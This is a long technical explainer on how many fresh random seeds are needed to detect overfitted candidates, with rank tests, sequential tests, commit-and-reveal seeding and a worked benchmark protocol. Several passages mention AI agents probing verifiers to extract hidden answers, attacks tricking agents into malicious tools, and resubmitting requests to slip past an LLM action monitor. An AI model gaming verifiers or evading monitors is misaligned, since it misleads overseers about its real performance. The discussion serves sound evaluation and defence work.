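Catching an overfitted candidate after a search takes far fewer seeds than preventing the search from producing one, because a fresh-seed test checks one frozen candidate, while a verifier has to hold up against every candidate the search might submit. For example, with public tests, a verifier needs about 552,000 seeds to reject, with 99% confidence, every 1,000-byte program that fails on one random input in a hundred. Catching one such program after the search takes 459 fresh seeds at the same confidence.

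Even that case is hard, because the program is nearly always right. The number of fresh seeds needed depends on how often the candidate fails, or on how far its score drops relative to the normal variation between seeds.

### When one failure is enough

A correct matrix product never fails Freivalds' test, and a correct sorting program never returns an unsorted list. In tasks like these, one failure on a fresh seed proves that the candidate is wrong, so the only risk is missing it. A candidate that fails on a fraction p of seeds passes n independent fresh seeds with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance at 5% or less, we need

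n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Fresh-seed failure rate (p) | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Seeds for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

A few fresh seeds are enough to detect severe overfitting. The two-legged robot that scored 301.5 on its verifier's only course reached the end of at most about three new courses in ten. If it had been tested on three new courses, it would have had about a 97% chance of failing to finish at least one.

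Rare failures take many seeds to detect, because the number needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to safety tests of language models and also gets 299 trials for a harm rate of 1%.

If a candidate passes all n fresh seeds, rearranging the formula shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After five clean runs the limit is 45%, so a re-run on five seeds rules out only candidates that fail about half the time or more.

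A clean result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that readers can't tell whether a reported rate of 0% means zero failures unless the report also gives its rounding rule. Rounded to the nearest percent, two failures in 500 runs give the same 0% rate as no failures in five runs.

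The 5% in these calculations is the chance that a bad candidate passes, not the chance that a passing candidate is bad, which also depends on the share of finalists that are bad. A candidate with a failure rate of 10% passes 29 seeds 4.7% of the time. If half of all finalists are like that and the rest are sound, about 4.5% of those that pass will be bad. If nine in ten finalists are bad, about 30% of those that pass will be. A search that often finds ways to exploit its verifier therefore needs a stricter test.

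Testing many candidates also raises the number. Imagine an organiser who retests the top 50 entries on a leaderboard, all of which fail 10% of the time. With 29 seeds each, two or three of them would slip through on average. To catch all 50 with 95% confidence, the chance of missing any one has to be at most 0.05/50, or one in a thousand:

n ≥ ln(0.05/50) / ln(0.9) = 65.6

Each entry needs 66 seeds. The entries can share the same 66, even if their errors are related. Every tenfold increase in the number of entries adds about 22 seeds.

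### When sound solutions sometimes fail

A good walking controller may still fall on an unusually rough course, so one failure proves little. The tester then has to choose a number of failures that counts as too many, and there are two ways to be wrong. Say that sound controllers fail on 2% of seeds and overfitted ones on 20%. With 30 fresh seeds, the binomial distribution gives these error rates:

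| Reject after this many failures | Sound controllers rejected | Overfitted controllers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 12% | 99% |
| 3 | 2% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 88% |

Three is a sensible threshold here. The tester has to set it before running the seeds, since anyone who has seen the results can pick a threshold that gives the verdict they want.

Telling two failure rates apart takes more seeds when the rates are closer. To distinguish 2% from 10% about as reliably, you need roughly 100 seeds and a threshold of six failures, which gives 1.5% false alarms and 94% detection. Clean runs are especially poor at separating two low rates. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate by a factor of ten.

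In practice, the tester usually has to estimate the 2% figure for sound solutions from a baseline, whose own rate is uncertain. *Physical AI* warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only through sampling noise. Running the baseline and the program being tested on the same fresh seeds helps, because McNemar's test can then ignore every seed on which both pass or both fail. If the two programs were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning on any remaining seed, and the baseline would win on all of five such seeds with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

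If any seed fails, the rule of three no longer applies, but the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact limit. It finds the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still occur 5% of the time. For 50 fresh seeds, the limit is 5.8% after no failures, 9.1% after one and 12.1% after two. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) use the same method to show that a system is unreliable. They ran AI agents 1,000 times on lists of software tools that included misleading entries. Under the two hardest conditions, they concluded with 95% confidence that the agents met the specification in no more than about 20% of trials.

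### When the verifier returns a score

For numeric scores, we want to detect when a candidate's true score is below a reference value. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidate's score across seeds, and δ the smallest shortfall worth detecting. The average of n fresh scores has a standard error of σ/√n. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the result counts as a shortfall if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors below the reference. This happens 5% of the time when the candidate's true score equals the reference.

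If the candidate is really δ worse, its average will be centred δ below the reference. For an 80% chance of detection, that centre has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond the test's cut-off. So δ must equal (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n, and solving for n gives the general formula

n ≈ ((z₁₋α + z_power) × σ/δ)²

where z₁₋α and z_power are the two numbers of standard errors.

| True shortfall | Seeds for 80% detection | Seeds for 95% detection |
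|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 7 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 44 |
| 1/4 | 99 | 174 |
| 1/10 | 619 | 1,083 |

These figures apply when the tester already knows σ. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs 8 seeds instead of 7, and 27 instead of 25.

These seed counts also assume a fixed reference value. When the reference is another program's average, that average is noisy too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers this case for reinforcement learning, where each seed means a whole training run. It assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and uses a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power then takes 16 seeds for each program, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99.

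Running both programs on the same seeds can greatly reduce the number of seeds needed. In the earlier example, where both standard deviations were 10 points and the correlation was 0.9, a one-sided test for a 5-point shortfall needs about seven shared seeds, compared with about 50 per program when the seeds are separate.

The correlation is rarely known in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation of the paired difference, and putting it into a formula like the one above. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the pilot's estimate. The number of seeds needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a plan for 25 seeds might need as few as 12 or as many as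 83, and it is safer to round up generously.

### Choosing the reference value

The winner's curse almost always inflates the candidate's measured score from the search, so a test that used this score as the reference would mostly confirm what we already know. For the best of 100 equally good candidates scored on 25 seeds, the excess is about half a standard deviation, so a re-run on 25 fresh seeds would detect a shortfall about 80% of the time. With a few hundred fresh seeds it would do so nearly always, even though this candidate is as good as any other in the search.

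A more useful reference for the test is the score the candidate is supposed to achieve. If a controller has to score 70 to be worth using, the reference is 70. If the claim is that the search improved on an existing program, the reference is that program's score on the same fresh seeds. A candidate that scored 80 in the search and 75 on fresh seeds may still comfortably beat a baseline of 60.

The size of the drop is still worth reporting, with an interval around it, because a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" doesn't show how much the published score overstated the result.

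### A rank test for selection on the seed

A different test checks whether the verifier's seed influenced the choice of candidate. It needs no baseline, no estimate of σ and no assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

One test for overfitting is to run the frozen candidate on n fresh seeds and rank its score on the verifier's seed among all n + 1 scores. If nobody used the verifier's seed to choose or tune the candidate, that seed is just another random draw, so it produces the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. Getting this probability down to 5% takes at least 19 fresh seeds, and with 19, the candidate must score higher on the verifier's seed than on every fresh one.

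Spatial statisticians have long used this test to check, for example, whether a model fits the locations of trees in a forest. With 19 simulated patterns and a 5% significance level, they reject the model only if the real pattern is the most extreme of the 20, as Fend and Redenbach (2025) explain in *Goodness-of-fit tests for spatial point processes*.

If b of the n fresh scores are at least as high as the old one, the p-value is

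(b + 1) / (n + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complain that many genetics papers use b/n instead of (b+1)/(n+1). The mistake matters most when there are few fresh seeds. With 20 fresh seeds, b/n is 5% if one fresh score beats the old one, but the verifier's seed lands in the top two of 21 by chance 9.5% of the time. b/n can also give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of fresh seeds can justify.

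In the simplest case, a search tries N equally good candidates on one seed, and their errors are independent. The winner's old score is the highest of N random draws, and its 19 fresh scores are 19 more draws from the same distribution. The old score therefore beats all 19 fresh ones, and the test catches the selection, with probability N/(N + 19). This is 98% for 1,000 candidates, 84% for 100 and 34% for 10.

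Extra fresh seeds barely help in the last case, because the single old score holds too little information. Even with unlimited fresh seeds, the test would catch the best of 10 candidates only 40% of the time, which is how often at least one of ten draws lands in the top 5% of the distribution.

With more verifier seeds, fewer fresh ones are needed. If the verifier used three seeds, three fresh ones are enough to reach the 5% level. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores came from the verifier's seeds, so if those three scores are all higher than the three fresh ones, the p-value is 1/20.

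A rejection shows that the candidate was selected using the verifier's seed, not that the solution is bad. The winner of a long search will usually fail this test but may still be the best program available. A poor program that nobody tuned to the seed will usually pass.

The test is nearly useless for pass/fail scores because they produce so many ties. With 19 fresh seeds, a candidate that passed on the old seed would have to fail on every new one before the p-value reached 5%. The test also needs a correction when used for mass screening, because about 50 of every 1,000 honest submissions will have their old-seed score rank first out of 20 by chance. If the old seed happens to be easy for everyone, many of these false alarms will occur at once. Ranking the candidate's lead over an independent baseline, instead of its raw score, removes much of this shared effect.

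### How three seeds can mislead

The formulas for numeric scores work best when scores cluster around an average, but some tasks have only two outcomes. Li and colleagues tested one of their rewritten reinforcement-learning algorithms on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each training run either produced an agent that solved the task, scoring about −130, or failed and scored exactly −200. In a first test on three seeds, two of the three runs failed and the average score was −178.6. On ten seeds, two of the ten runs failed and the average was −144.9.

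The first result was unlucky, but not remarkably so. If 80% of runs succeed and successful runs average −131, as they did here, a three-seed test will come out like this:

| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | −131 |
| 2 | 38% | −154 |
| 1 | 10% | −177 |
| 0 | 1% | −200 |

The eight successful runs scored between −121 and −154, and every failure scored −200, so an average over three seeds depends mostly on how many runs failed. Reporting the success rate separately from the typical score of a successful run would be clearer.

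Ten seeds still leave the success rate uncertain. Eight successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The first test had one success, whose score must have been about −135.8. None of the ten later scores matches it, so the ten appear to be new runs. Counting all thirteen runs gives nine successes, or 69%. Li and colleagues disclose the earlier result, but an average that leaves out an unlucky first batch tends to be too favourable.

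Telling whether the new algorithm beats the original is much easier. The new one succeeded on eight of ten seeds, and the original failed on all ten. If the two were equally good, all eight successes in the twenty runs would come from the new algorithm only about once in 2,800 times.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured where this kind of variation comes from. The task was to find a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a small grid world that the agent can see only in part. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without on the same 30 seeds, then replayed every saved agent three times with new random choices of action. The network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often. The replays made it possible to separate real differences between trained agents from luck in a single evaluation, and so to calculate how many seeds a paired comparison would need:

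| True gap | Seeds needed, using the success rate | Seeds needed, using a yes/no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

An agent counted as having "acquired" the task if it scored at least 75% twice in a row during training. About 76% of the variation in this yes/no verdict was evaluation noise. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved agents, 8 of the 30 verdicts for the network with memory changed. An agent close to the threshold can land on either side of it, and the verdict doesn't record how close it was.

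The two columns are not quite comparable, since a 10-point gap in the share of agents that acquire a task differs from a 10-point gap in success rate. The actual gap in verdicts, 26 agents against none, was so large that a few seeds would have been enough to detect it. Still, the advice to use the score when there is one, rather than a verdict derived from it, seems sound.

The best way to reduce the noise depended on its source. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap from 369 to 183 for the verdict, but only from 43 to 36 for the success rate, where most of the variation came from training. For claims about new maps, the main limit was the number of test maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the fixed set of maps and 178 for maps in general.

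Both studies varied training seeds, so each extra seed meant another training run. If a verifier only draws test inputs for a finished program, its scores may vary much less across seeds, and each run usually takes much less compute. Designers of such a verifier should run a pilot before adopting the counts above.

Results from a handful of seeds can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs that were identical apart from the seed. Divided into two groups of five, they looked like two different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. An exact permutation test on the ten final scores could not give a two-sided p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008, because there are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a guide to choosing the number of seeds. It warns that the true error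 rates of the usual tests can differ from the stated ones when the data break the tests' assumptions, as two-outcome scores like MountainCar's do.

### Stopping early

When fresh runs are slow, checking the results as they come in and stopping once the answer looks clear can save time, but whether this is safe depends on the statistical test.

If sound solutions never fail, the tester can stop at the first failure, because later runs cannot change the verdict. A candidate with a failure rate of 10% will then use fewer than ten of its 29 seeds on average. The test with 30 seeds and a threshold of three can likewise stop at the third failure, which for an overfitted controller comes after 15 runs on average. A tester who stops after ten clean runs, however, cannot report the confidence that 29 clean runs would give.

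Tests based on averages are different because an average fluctuates as results come in, and each check is another chance for it to cross the threshold by luck. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 fair coin tosses and applies an ordinary 5% test for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 of them. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm 16.5% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), on evaluating game-playing agents, simulates 2,000 comparisons in which no effect exists and monitors them continuously for up to 5,000 hands. Stopping at the first favourable result produced a false claim of an effect in 61% of the comparisons, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

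An anytime-valid test stays valid however often you check the results. The simplest kind works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is sound. You start with a stake of 1 and use the earlier failure rates of 2% for sound controllers and 20% for overfitted ones. After each failure, you multiply the stake by 0.20/0.02 = 10. After each pass, you multiply it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If the controller is sound, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (0.80/0.98) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a sound controller's stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20.

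The tester can therefore check after every run and reject as soon as the stake reaches 20. Two failures in the first nine runs are enough, or three in the first 22. The tester must choose the two failure rates beforehand, but not the number of runs.

This freedom usually reduces power somewhat. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates a system that checks results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, to decide whether a new robot controller should replace the old one. When it used McNemar's test at every check, the system promoted a controller that was no better 16.1% of the time. With two anytime-valid tests, it did so less than 1% of the time. One of these tests detected a real 8-point improvement in 61% of simulations and the other in 86%, so power depends a lot on which test is used.

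Early stopping can also save runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test for comparing robot controllers step by step, and confirms that an ordinary test loses its error guarantee when used this way. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test of this kind saved up to 32% of trials with no loss of statistical power.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) gives a way to convert any ordinary test into one that can stop early. After each run, the method calculates the probability that the full-length test would end in a rejection if all the remaining results came from a sound candidate, and it stops when that probability is high enough. The reasoning is similar to that for the bet. If the full test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the probability starts at 2.5% and, for a sound candidate, stays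 there on average. By Ville's inequality, it then reaches 50% at most one time in twenty.

### Runs that share their luck

Every count so far assumes independent runs, but repeating a check adds little if the repeats make the same mistakes. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated verifiers that each give the wrong verdict 35% of the time. A majority vote of five raised accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, from 66% to 77%, close to what the binomial formula predicts for independent errors. When the verifiers shared more of their errors, but each was still wrong just as often, the gain shrank steadily, reaching zero when they shared all of them.

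Real verifiers showed a similar pattern. Five checks whose errors had little in common reached 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for five that shared a cause of error, at almost the same cost. But even with independent errors, voting made the result worse when each simulated verifier was wrong 65% of the time.

Results from fresh seeds can also be correlated, as when several seeds set different starting positions in the same maze. For example, if a controller fails from every position in 10% of mazes and works from every position in the rest, testing it once in each of 29 new mazes gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Spreading the 29 runs over five new mazes gives only a 41% chance.

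Real tests often include repeated runs that may not be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examines safety results published by AI developers, including one from repeated attempts at a single task, and says that such attempts cannot simply be treated as independent trials. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. The sample size should therefore be the number of fresh draws. Six runs on each of five mazes give a sample of five mazes, and a claim about mazes in general needs 29 mazes to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

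## How can a benchmark stay reproducible without exposing its seeds?

A benchmark needs less of this retesting if nobody knows its seeds while a search is running, and it can still be reproducible if the seeds are available afterwards. For example, a verifier can take a new seed from the operating system's source of randomness, score a candidate and write the seed to a log. No search could have fitted the candidate to that seed, because nobody could have predicted it. Anyone who reads the log later can rerun the verifier and should get the same score, apart from differences caused by hardware and software.

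This distinction resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it. Candidates are easier to compare when they share seeds, so benchmark designers will often want to reuse the same draws. Every score the benchmark returns then gives a search some information about draws that later candidates will face.

### Five designs

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
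| A larger fixed, public set | Lucky selection and light tuning | Every evaluation takes longer | Programs can recognise the known tests |
| A fixed, hidden set | Reading the seeds and preparing answers | Outsiders cannot replay scores | Repeated scores reveal the draws |
| Seeds that change during the search, with more for leading candidates | A lucky score that lasts | The search must rescore its leaders | Early rounds can mislead, and the winner's score is still inflated |
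| Public development seeds and one final score on sealed seeds | Fitting to the final seeds | No official feedback during development | The seeds leak, or a team gets several "final" scores |
| Seeds drawn and published after submissions close | Fitting and leaks | Scoring happens in rounds | A team enters many variants and reports the best |

The simplest option is a larger public set of seeds, which suits candidates that cannot express much, such as a controller with a few dozen weights. Programs can store answers, so the guarantees require hundreds of thousands of public seeds for them.

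Changing the seeds helps the search. SMAC's adaptive version, which gave more seeds to the leading settings, did best in the Saps experiment. But Eggensperger and colleagues describe a rare failure on one set of puzzles, where SMAC's tuned settings did worse than the defaults even on the training problems. SMAC can replace its best settings before trying the new ones on every problem, and the problems it has tried may not represent the rest.

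Software testers often combine fixed and changing random inputs. Hypothesis, a Python library that tests code on randomly generated inputs, has a setting that derives the seed from a hash of the test's code, so the inputs stay the same until somebody changes the test or upgrades the software. Its documentation suggests running quick deterministic tests after every code change and a longer randomised test each night. Developers can then add any input that fails overnight to the fixed tests. A benchmark can similarly use fixed seeds for debugging and new seeds for official scores.

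The last two designs are the strongest for published scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used a similar split, but of tasks instead of seeds. They had language models rewrite their own harness (the prompts, tools and memory around a model) to do better on 89 command-line tasks. When the search and the final score used the same tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final score, the average was 63.2% both before and after the search. They interpret this as a strong tendency to overfit, but the gain that disappeared was only about two tasks out of 89.

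### Committing to a secret

Hidden seeds require trust, because an operator could change them after seeing the submissions. A technique called commit-and-reveal prevents this:

1. The operator draws a long random number, the secret, and publishes its hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random input from its fingerprint or to find a second input that matches.
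2. Teams submit their candidates, and the operator scores them on seeds calculated from the secret.
3. The operator publishes the secret. Anyone can now check it against the hash, calculate the seeds and replay the scores.

The secret should have around 256 bits. If the operator publishes the hash of an ordinary 32-bit seed, a submitter can hash all 4.3 billion possibilities in minutes and find the match. If the test generator is public, a single leaked test input can also reveal a short seed, because the submitter can try every seed until one reproduces that input.

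A commitment doesn't prove that the operator chose the secret fairly. An operator who favours one entry can try a thousand secrets and commit to the one that gives it the best score, or give the secret to a friend. Sharing the choice makes this harder. In *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), a scheme for generating public random numbers, every participant commits to a secret and the final number depends on all of them. In such schemes, the last person to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue if it is unfavourable. *Commit-Reveal²* therefore requires a deposit from each participant and randomises the order in which they reveal their secrets.

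A simpler option is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes new random numbers at set times. The US standards institute, NIST, runs one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes several procedures that fix a list first and draw from it later. Election auditors, for example, fix the list of ballots before they draw a sample to check. In NIST's version, an auditor publishes a statement S and calculates the seed from S and a later beacon value R:

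seed = Hash(S ∥ R)

where ∥ means joining the two together. In a benchmark, S would contain the scoring rules and the hash of every submission. Neither the operator nor the teams can know the seed while they can still change anything in S.

### Seeds derived from the submission

A verifier could instead calculate the seed from the submission alone, as Hash(submission). Nobody has to store the seed, since anyone with the submission can recalculate it. Each new candidate also gets new random draws, so a search cannot carry over what it fitted to earlier draws.

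But submitters can calculate the hash too. Adding a space or a comment to a program changes its hash, and so its seed, without changing what the program does. A submitter can generate many variants, test each on its own seed and submit the one that scores highest. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, with 25 seeds, the best of 1,000 variants scored about 6.5 points too high, and the best of a million would score almost 10 too high. If the test is to finish five random courses, a walking controller that finishes only 28% of such courses will pass with about one variant in 580.

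Mixing the operator's secret into the hash stops submitters from running these trials at home. They no longer know which seed a variant will get, so every attempt uses up a real submission. The verifier still has to limit submissions, because each variant gets a new seed. With ten attempts, the expected excess in the same example is 3.1 points. Removing comments and spacing before hashing blocks the easiest variants, but a submitter can still change the ninth decimal place of a constant.

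Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, address the same problem in systems where a language model approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. These models often change their decision when the same evidence arrives in a different order, so Bounite and Iklassov show the model several shuffled versions and act only if enough of its answers agree. If every request got new shuffles, someone could resubmit a rejected request until it passed. They therefore calculate each shuffle from the request's content and fixed, secret keys. An identical request then gets identical shuffles, though they note that trivial edits to the content would still produce new ones. Kramár and colleagues similarly prefer a deterministic rule for detecting misuse, because attackers can exploit a randomised one by trying repeatedly.

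Taking the seed from public randomness released after teams submit solves the problem more completely. A team can prepare a million variants, but it has to choose one before the beacon value exists. The organiser still has to limit entries per team, or a team could enter hundreds and advertise only the luckiest.

All these schemes need a hash function that gives the same result everywhere, such as SHA-256. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable because, by default, its results for text change each time Python starts. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a benchmark for managing household energy, used it to derive some of its seeds, so two runs with the same settings may generate different data.

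### Replacing a seed that nobody chose

The same feature of Python affected the results of Agent Security Bench (ASB), which measures how often attackers can trick AI agents into using a malicious tool. ASB put the names of the agent's tools into a Python set, an unordered collection, so the order in which the agent saw them depended on Python's hash seed, which ASB did not fix. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven agents on 400 test cases with different hash seeds. Changing the seed from 0 to 1 changed between 7 and 59 verdicts, depending on the agent. The attacks' overall success rate moved by at most five points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

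Fixing the hash seed would have made the runs repeatable, but only by keeping one arbitrary tool order. Sorting the tools by name was worse because it put the malicious tool first. Every malicious tool's name in ASB starts with a capital letter, the harmless ones are in lower case, and computers normally sort capitals first. Against the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded in 193 cases with this order and in 118 with the reverse.

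Bounite and Iklassov instead drew a random 256-bit key, recorded it and used it to calculate a separate shuffle for each case. With the key fixed, changing Python's hash seed from 0 to 1 no longer changed any of the seven agents' verdicts. For three agents, they also repeated a run on another machine four days later and got identical verdicts.

The order of the tools still matters. Two different keys gave different verdicts in 13.6% of cases for the Llama agent, about the same rate as two different hash seeds. But the evaluator now controls this randomness and can average over it. Bounite and Iklassov calculate that it gives a single run's success rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and that averaging over eight keys reduces this to about 0.5. They recommend at least eight keys when the expected effect is small, with the same keys for both systems in a comparison.

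An evaluator could still try many keys and report only the most convenient one. Bounite and Iklassov therefore suggest taking the key from a randomness beacon or publishing its hash beforehand, though they did not publicly commit to their own keys. Recording the key does not make a commercial model's output repeatable. When Bounite and Iklassov reran two Gemini models through Google's service without changing anything, 13.8% and 8.1% of the verdicts differed.

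### EdgeBench's safeguards

While building *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's team found problems caused by several kinds of feedback and added safeguards against them. In control tasks, they replaced the single reused episode with hidden sets of seeds. They also limited the number of submissions and required waiting times between them, which restricts how often an agent can probe the verifier. They removed or combined detailed results that could reveal hidden answers, such as the separate errors that one agent had used as equations. They say these controls do not stop every adaptive attack.

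Wang and colleagues describe how five of the game tasks are scored. In a dungeon game called DCSS, the verifier averages the scores from five games on hidden seeds. A transport game uses five maps. A tactics game uses 60 games (three maps × ten seeds × two repeats), although having only three maps may limit how well the result carries over to new ones. In the 12-hour runs, agents had to wait two minutes between submissions, so they could make at most 360, and fewer if the games were slow. The system also scored the agent's current program every half hour without showing the agent the result.

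The final score is the highest from any of these evaluations, including the ones the agent never saw. The agent can't fit to scores it doesn't see, but taking the maximum still biases the result upward, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose the 24 half-hourly programs in a run are different but equally good, with unrelated errors, and each is scored on five seeds. The best score will then be too high by nearly 0.9 standard deviations of a single game's score, on average. Rescoring the winning program once on unused seeds would remove the bias.

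Real-time limits, like hidden seeds, can make a score hard to replay. In the DCSS task, each game stops after 900 seconds of real time, so a faster computer lets the same program play more turns. Limiting turns instead would make scores easier to reproduce, but it would no longer reward fast programs.

Other benchmarks publish the generator but keep the seeds private, so outsiders can inspect how the problems are made without seeing them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) creates its hidden engineering problems by redrawing the numbers in public ones. The generator keeps a new problem only if a reference program can solve it and no small change to that solution scores higher. Otherwise it draws again in a predetermined way, so one private seed determines the whole set. The benchmark publishes only summary results, because individual solutions would reveal the answers.

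*TeamBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents work together, releases three seeds and keeps others for its leaderboard. According to the paper, new seeds make memorising exact values less useful, but an agent can still benefit from having seen the same kind of task before.

### Why hidden seeds wear out

A search that keeps every change that raises the hidden score overfits to the hidden seeds just as it would to public ones. Suppose a verifier has 1,000 hidden seeds and returns an average rounded to a whole percentage. By Gallego's formula, with 95% confidence, overfitting inflates the score by less than about 16 points after ten replies. The limit rises to 48 points after 100 replies, and after 1,000 the formula guarantees nothing, though ordinary searches will usually inflate the score much less.

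Overfitting to the seeds also accumulates across teams. If a winning team publishes its program, other teams that build on it start with a program already selected on those seeds. A strict limit on each team's submissions slows this but does not prevent it.

Seeds are easy to replace if a program generates the tests. An organiser can check for overfitting by occasionally scoring the leading entries and an independent baseline on new seeds. If the leading entries' scores fall much further than the baseline's, the old seeds need replacing. The organiser should then rescore every entry still on the leaderboard, because the new seeds may produce easier or harder tests than the old ones.

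### A worked protocol

Suppose a benchmark tests programs, called controllers, that steer a walking robot across random ground, and scores them from 0 to 100. In a pilot, a typical controller's score has a standard deviation of 20 points across courses, and two controllers' scores on the same course have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between two controllers' scores on a course then also has a standard deviation of 20 points. Fifty teams enter, each with up to ten finalists.

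| Stage | Seeds | What teams learn |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 20 public seeds, plus any that teams generate themselves | Everything |
| Selection | 50 for each finalist, then 150 more for each team's best three | Nothing until scoring ends |
| Final score | 400 for each team's chosen controller and a baseline | All results, after scoring ends |
| Confirmation | 400 more for the overall winner and the baseline | All results, after scoring ends |

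**Before the competition**, the organiser publishes the course generator, the verifier, the software versions and the baseline's scores on the 20 public seeds. Teams can use these seeds to debug and to check that their computers reproduce the official scores. Twenty seeds are too few to optimise against, so teams should train on new courses from the generator and rescore their leading controllers as they go.

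The rules also specify the beacon, the time of the draw, and how failed runs count. ASB had no category for failed runs, so when the model server rejected every request in four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, ASB reported that no attack had succeeded. For the robot, a controller crash could score zero, while a power cut would mean repeating the run on the same seed and logging the repeat.

**At the deadline**, the organiser publishes the hash of every finalist. Let L be the complete list, and R the first beacon value after its publication. For each stage and each course number i, the verifier calculates

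seed = SHA-256(L ∥ R ∥ stage ∥ i)

and cuts the result to the length that the simulator accepts. It draws the whole course before the robot moves, and sets the controller's own random seed in the same way.

**Selection** starts with 50 courses per finalist. The standard error of the difference between two finalists is then 20/√50, or 2.8 points, so a finalist that is really four points better than another will rank above it about 92% of the time. The better finalist is eliminated only if at least three others outscore it. The top three then get 150 more courses each, which cuts the standard error to 1.4 points. This takes 950 episodes per team instead of the 2,000 needed to run all ten finalists on 200 courses. The winner's selection score will be slightly too high, so the organiser should not use it as the result.

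**The final score** has a standard error of 20/√400, or one point, and so does the difference from the baseline. A one-sided 5% test detects a true lead of 2.5 points over the baseline about 80% of the time. If a controller never falls on the 400 courses, we can be 95% confident that its true fall rate is below about 0.75%.

The software that runs this stage should make a second attempt difficult. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks on adverts, describes a strict version. Before opening the test data, it lists every model file with a checksum and states how the results will be judged. The program rejects any file that no longer reproduces its earlier validation score. It records each test before running it and will not repeat one, even after an interruption. One model file was not ready in time, so it was tested later under a separate list and left out of the planned judgement.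 *FLMNet* used MD5 checksums, which catch accidental changes, but a competition should use SHA-256 because people can construct two files with the same MD5.

**The confirmation stage** is there because choosing the top team is another selection. If all 50 controllers were equally good, the highest final score would be about 1.6 points above their average by luck. The extra 400 courses give an unbiased estimate of the winner's lead over the baseline but do not change the ranking.

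The whole competition takes 68,700 episodes. At ten seconds each, that is about 190 hours on one processor, or three hours on 64. If the standard deviation in the pilot had been 40 points instead of 20, the same precision would require four times as many courses.

**Afterwards**, the organiser publishes L, R, the controllers and the result of every episode, so anyone can recalculate the seeds and replay any course. Shao and colleagues also recommend keeping the verifier's raw messages and the hashes of the submitted files, so others can trace how a score arose. Teams can use the published seeds for development in the next round, which gets a new list and beacon value.
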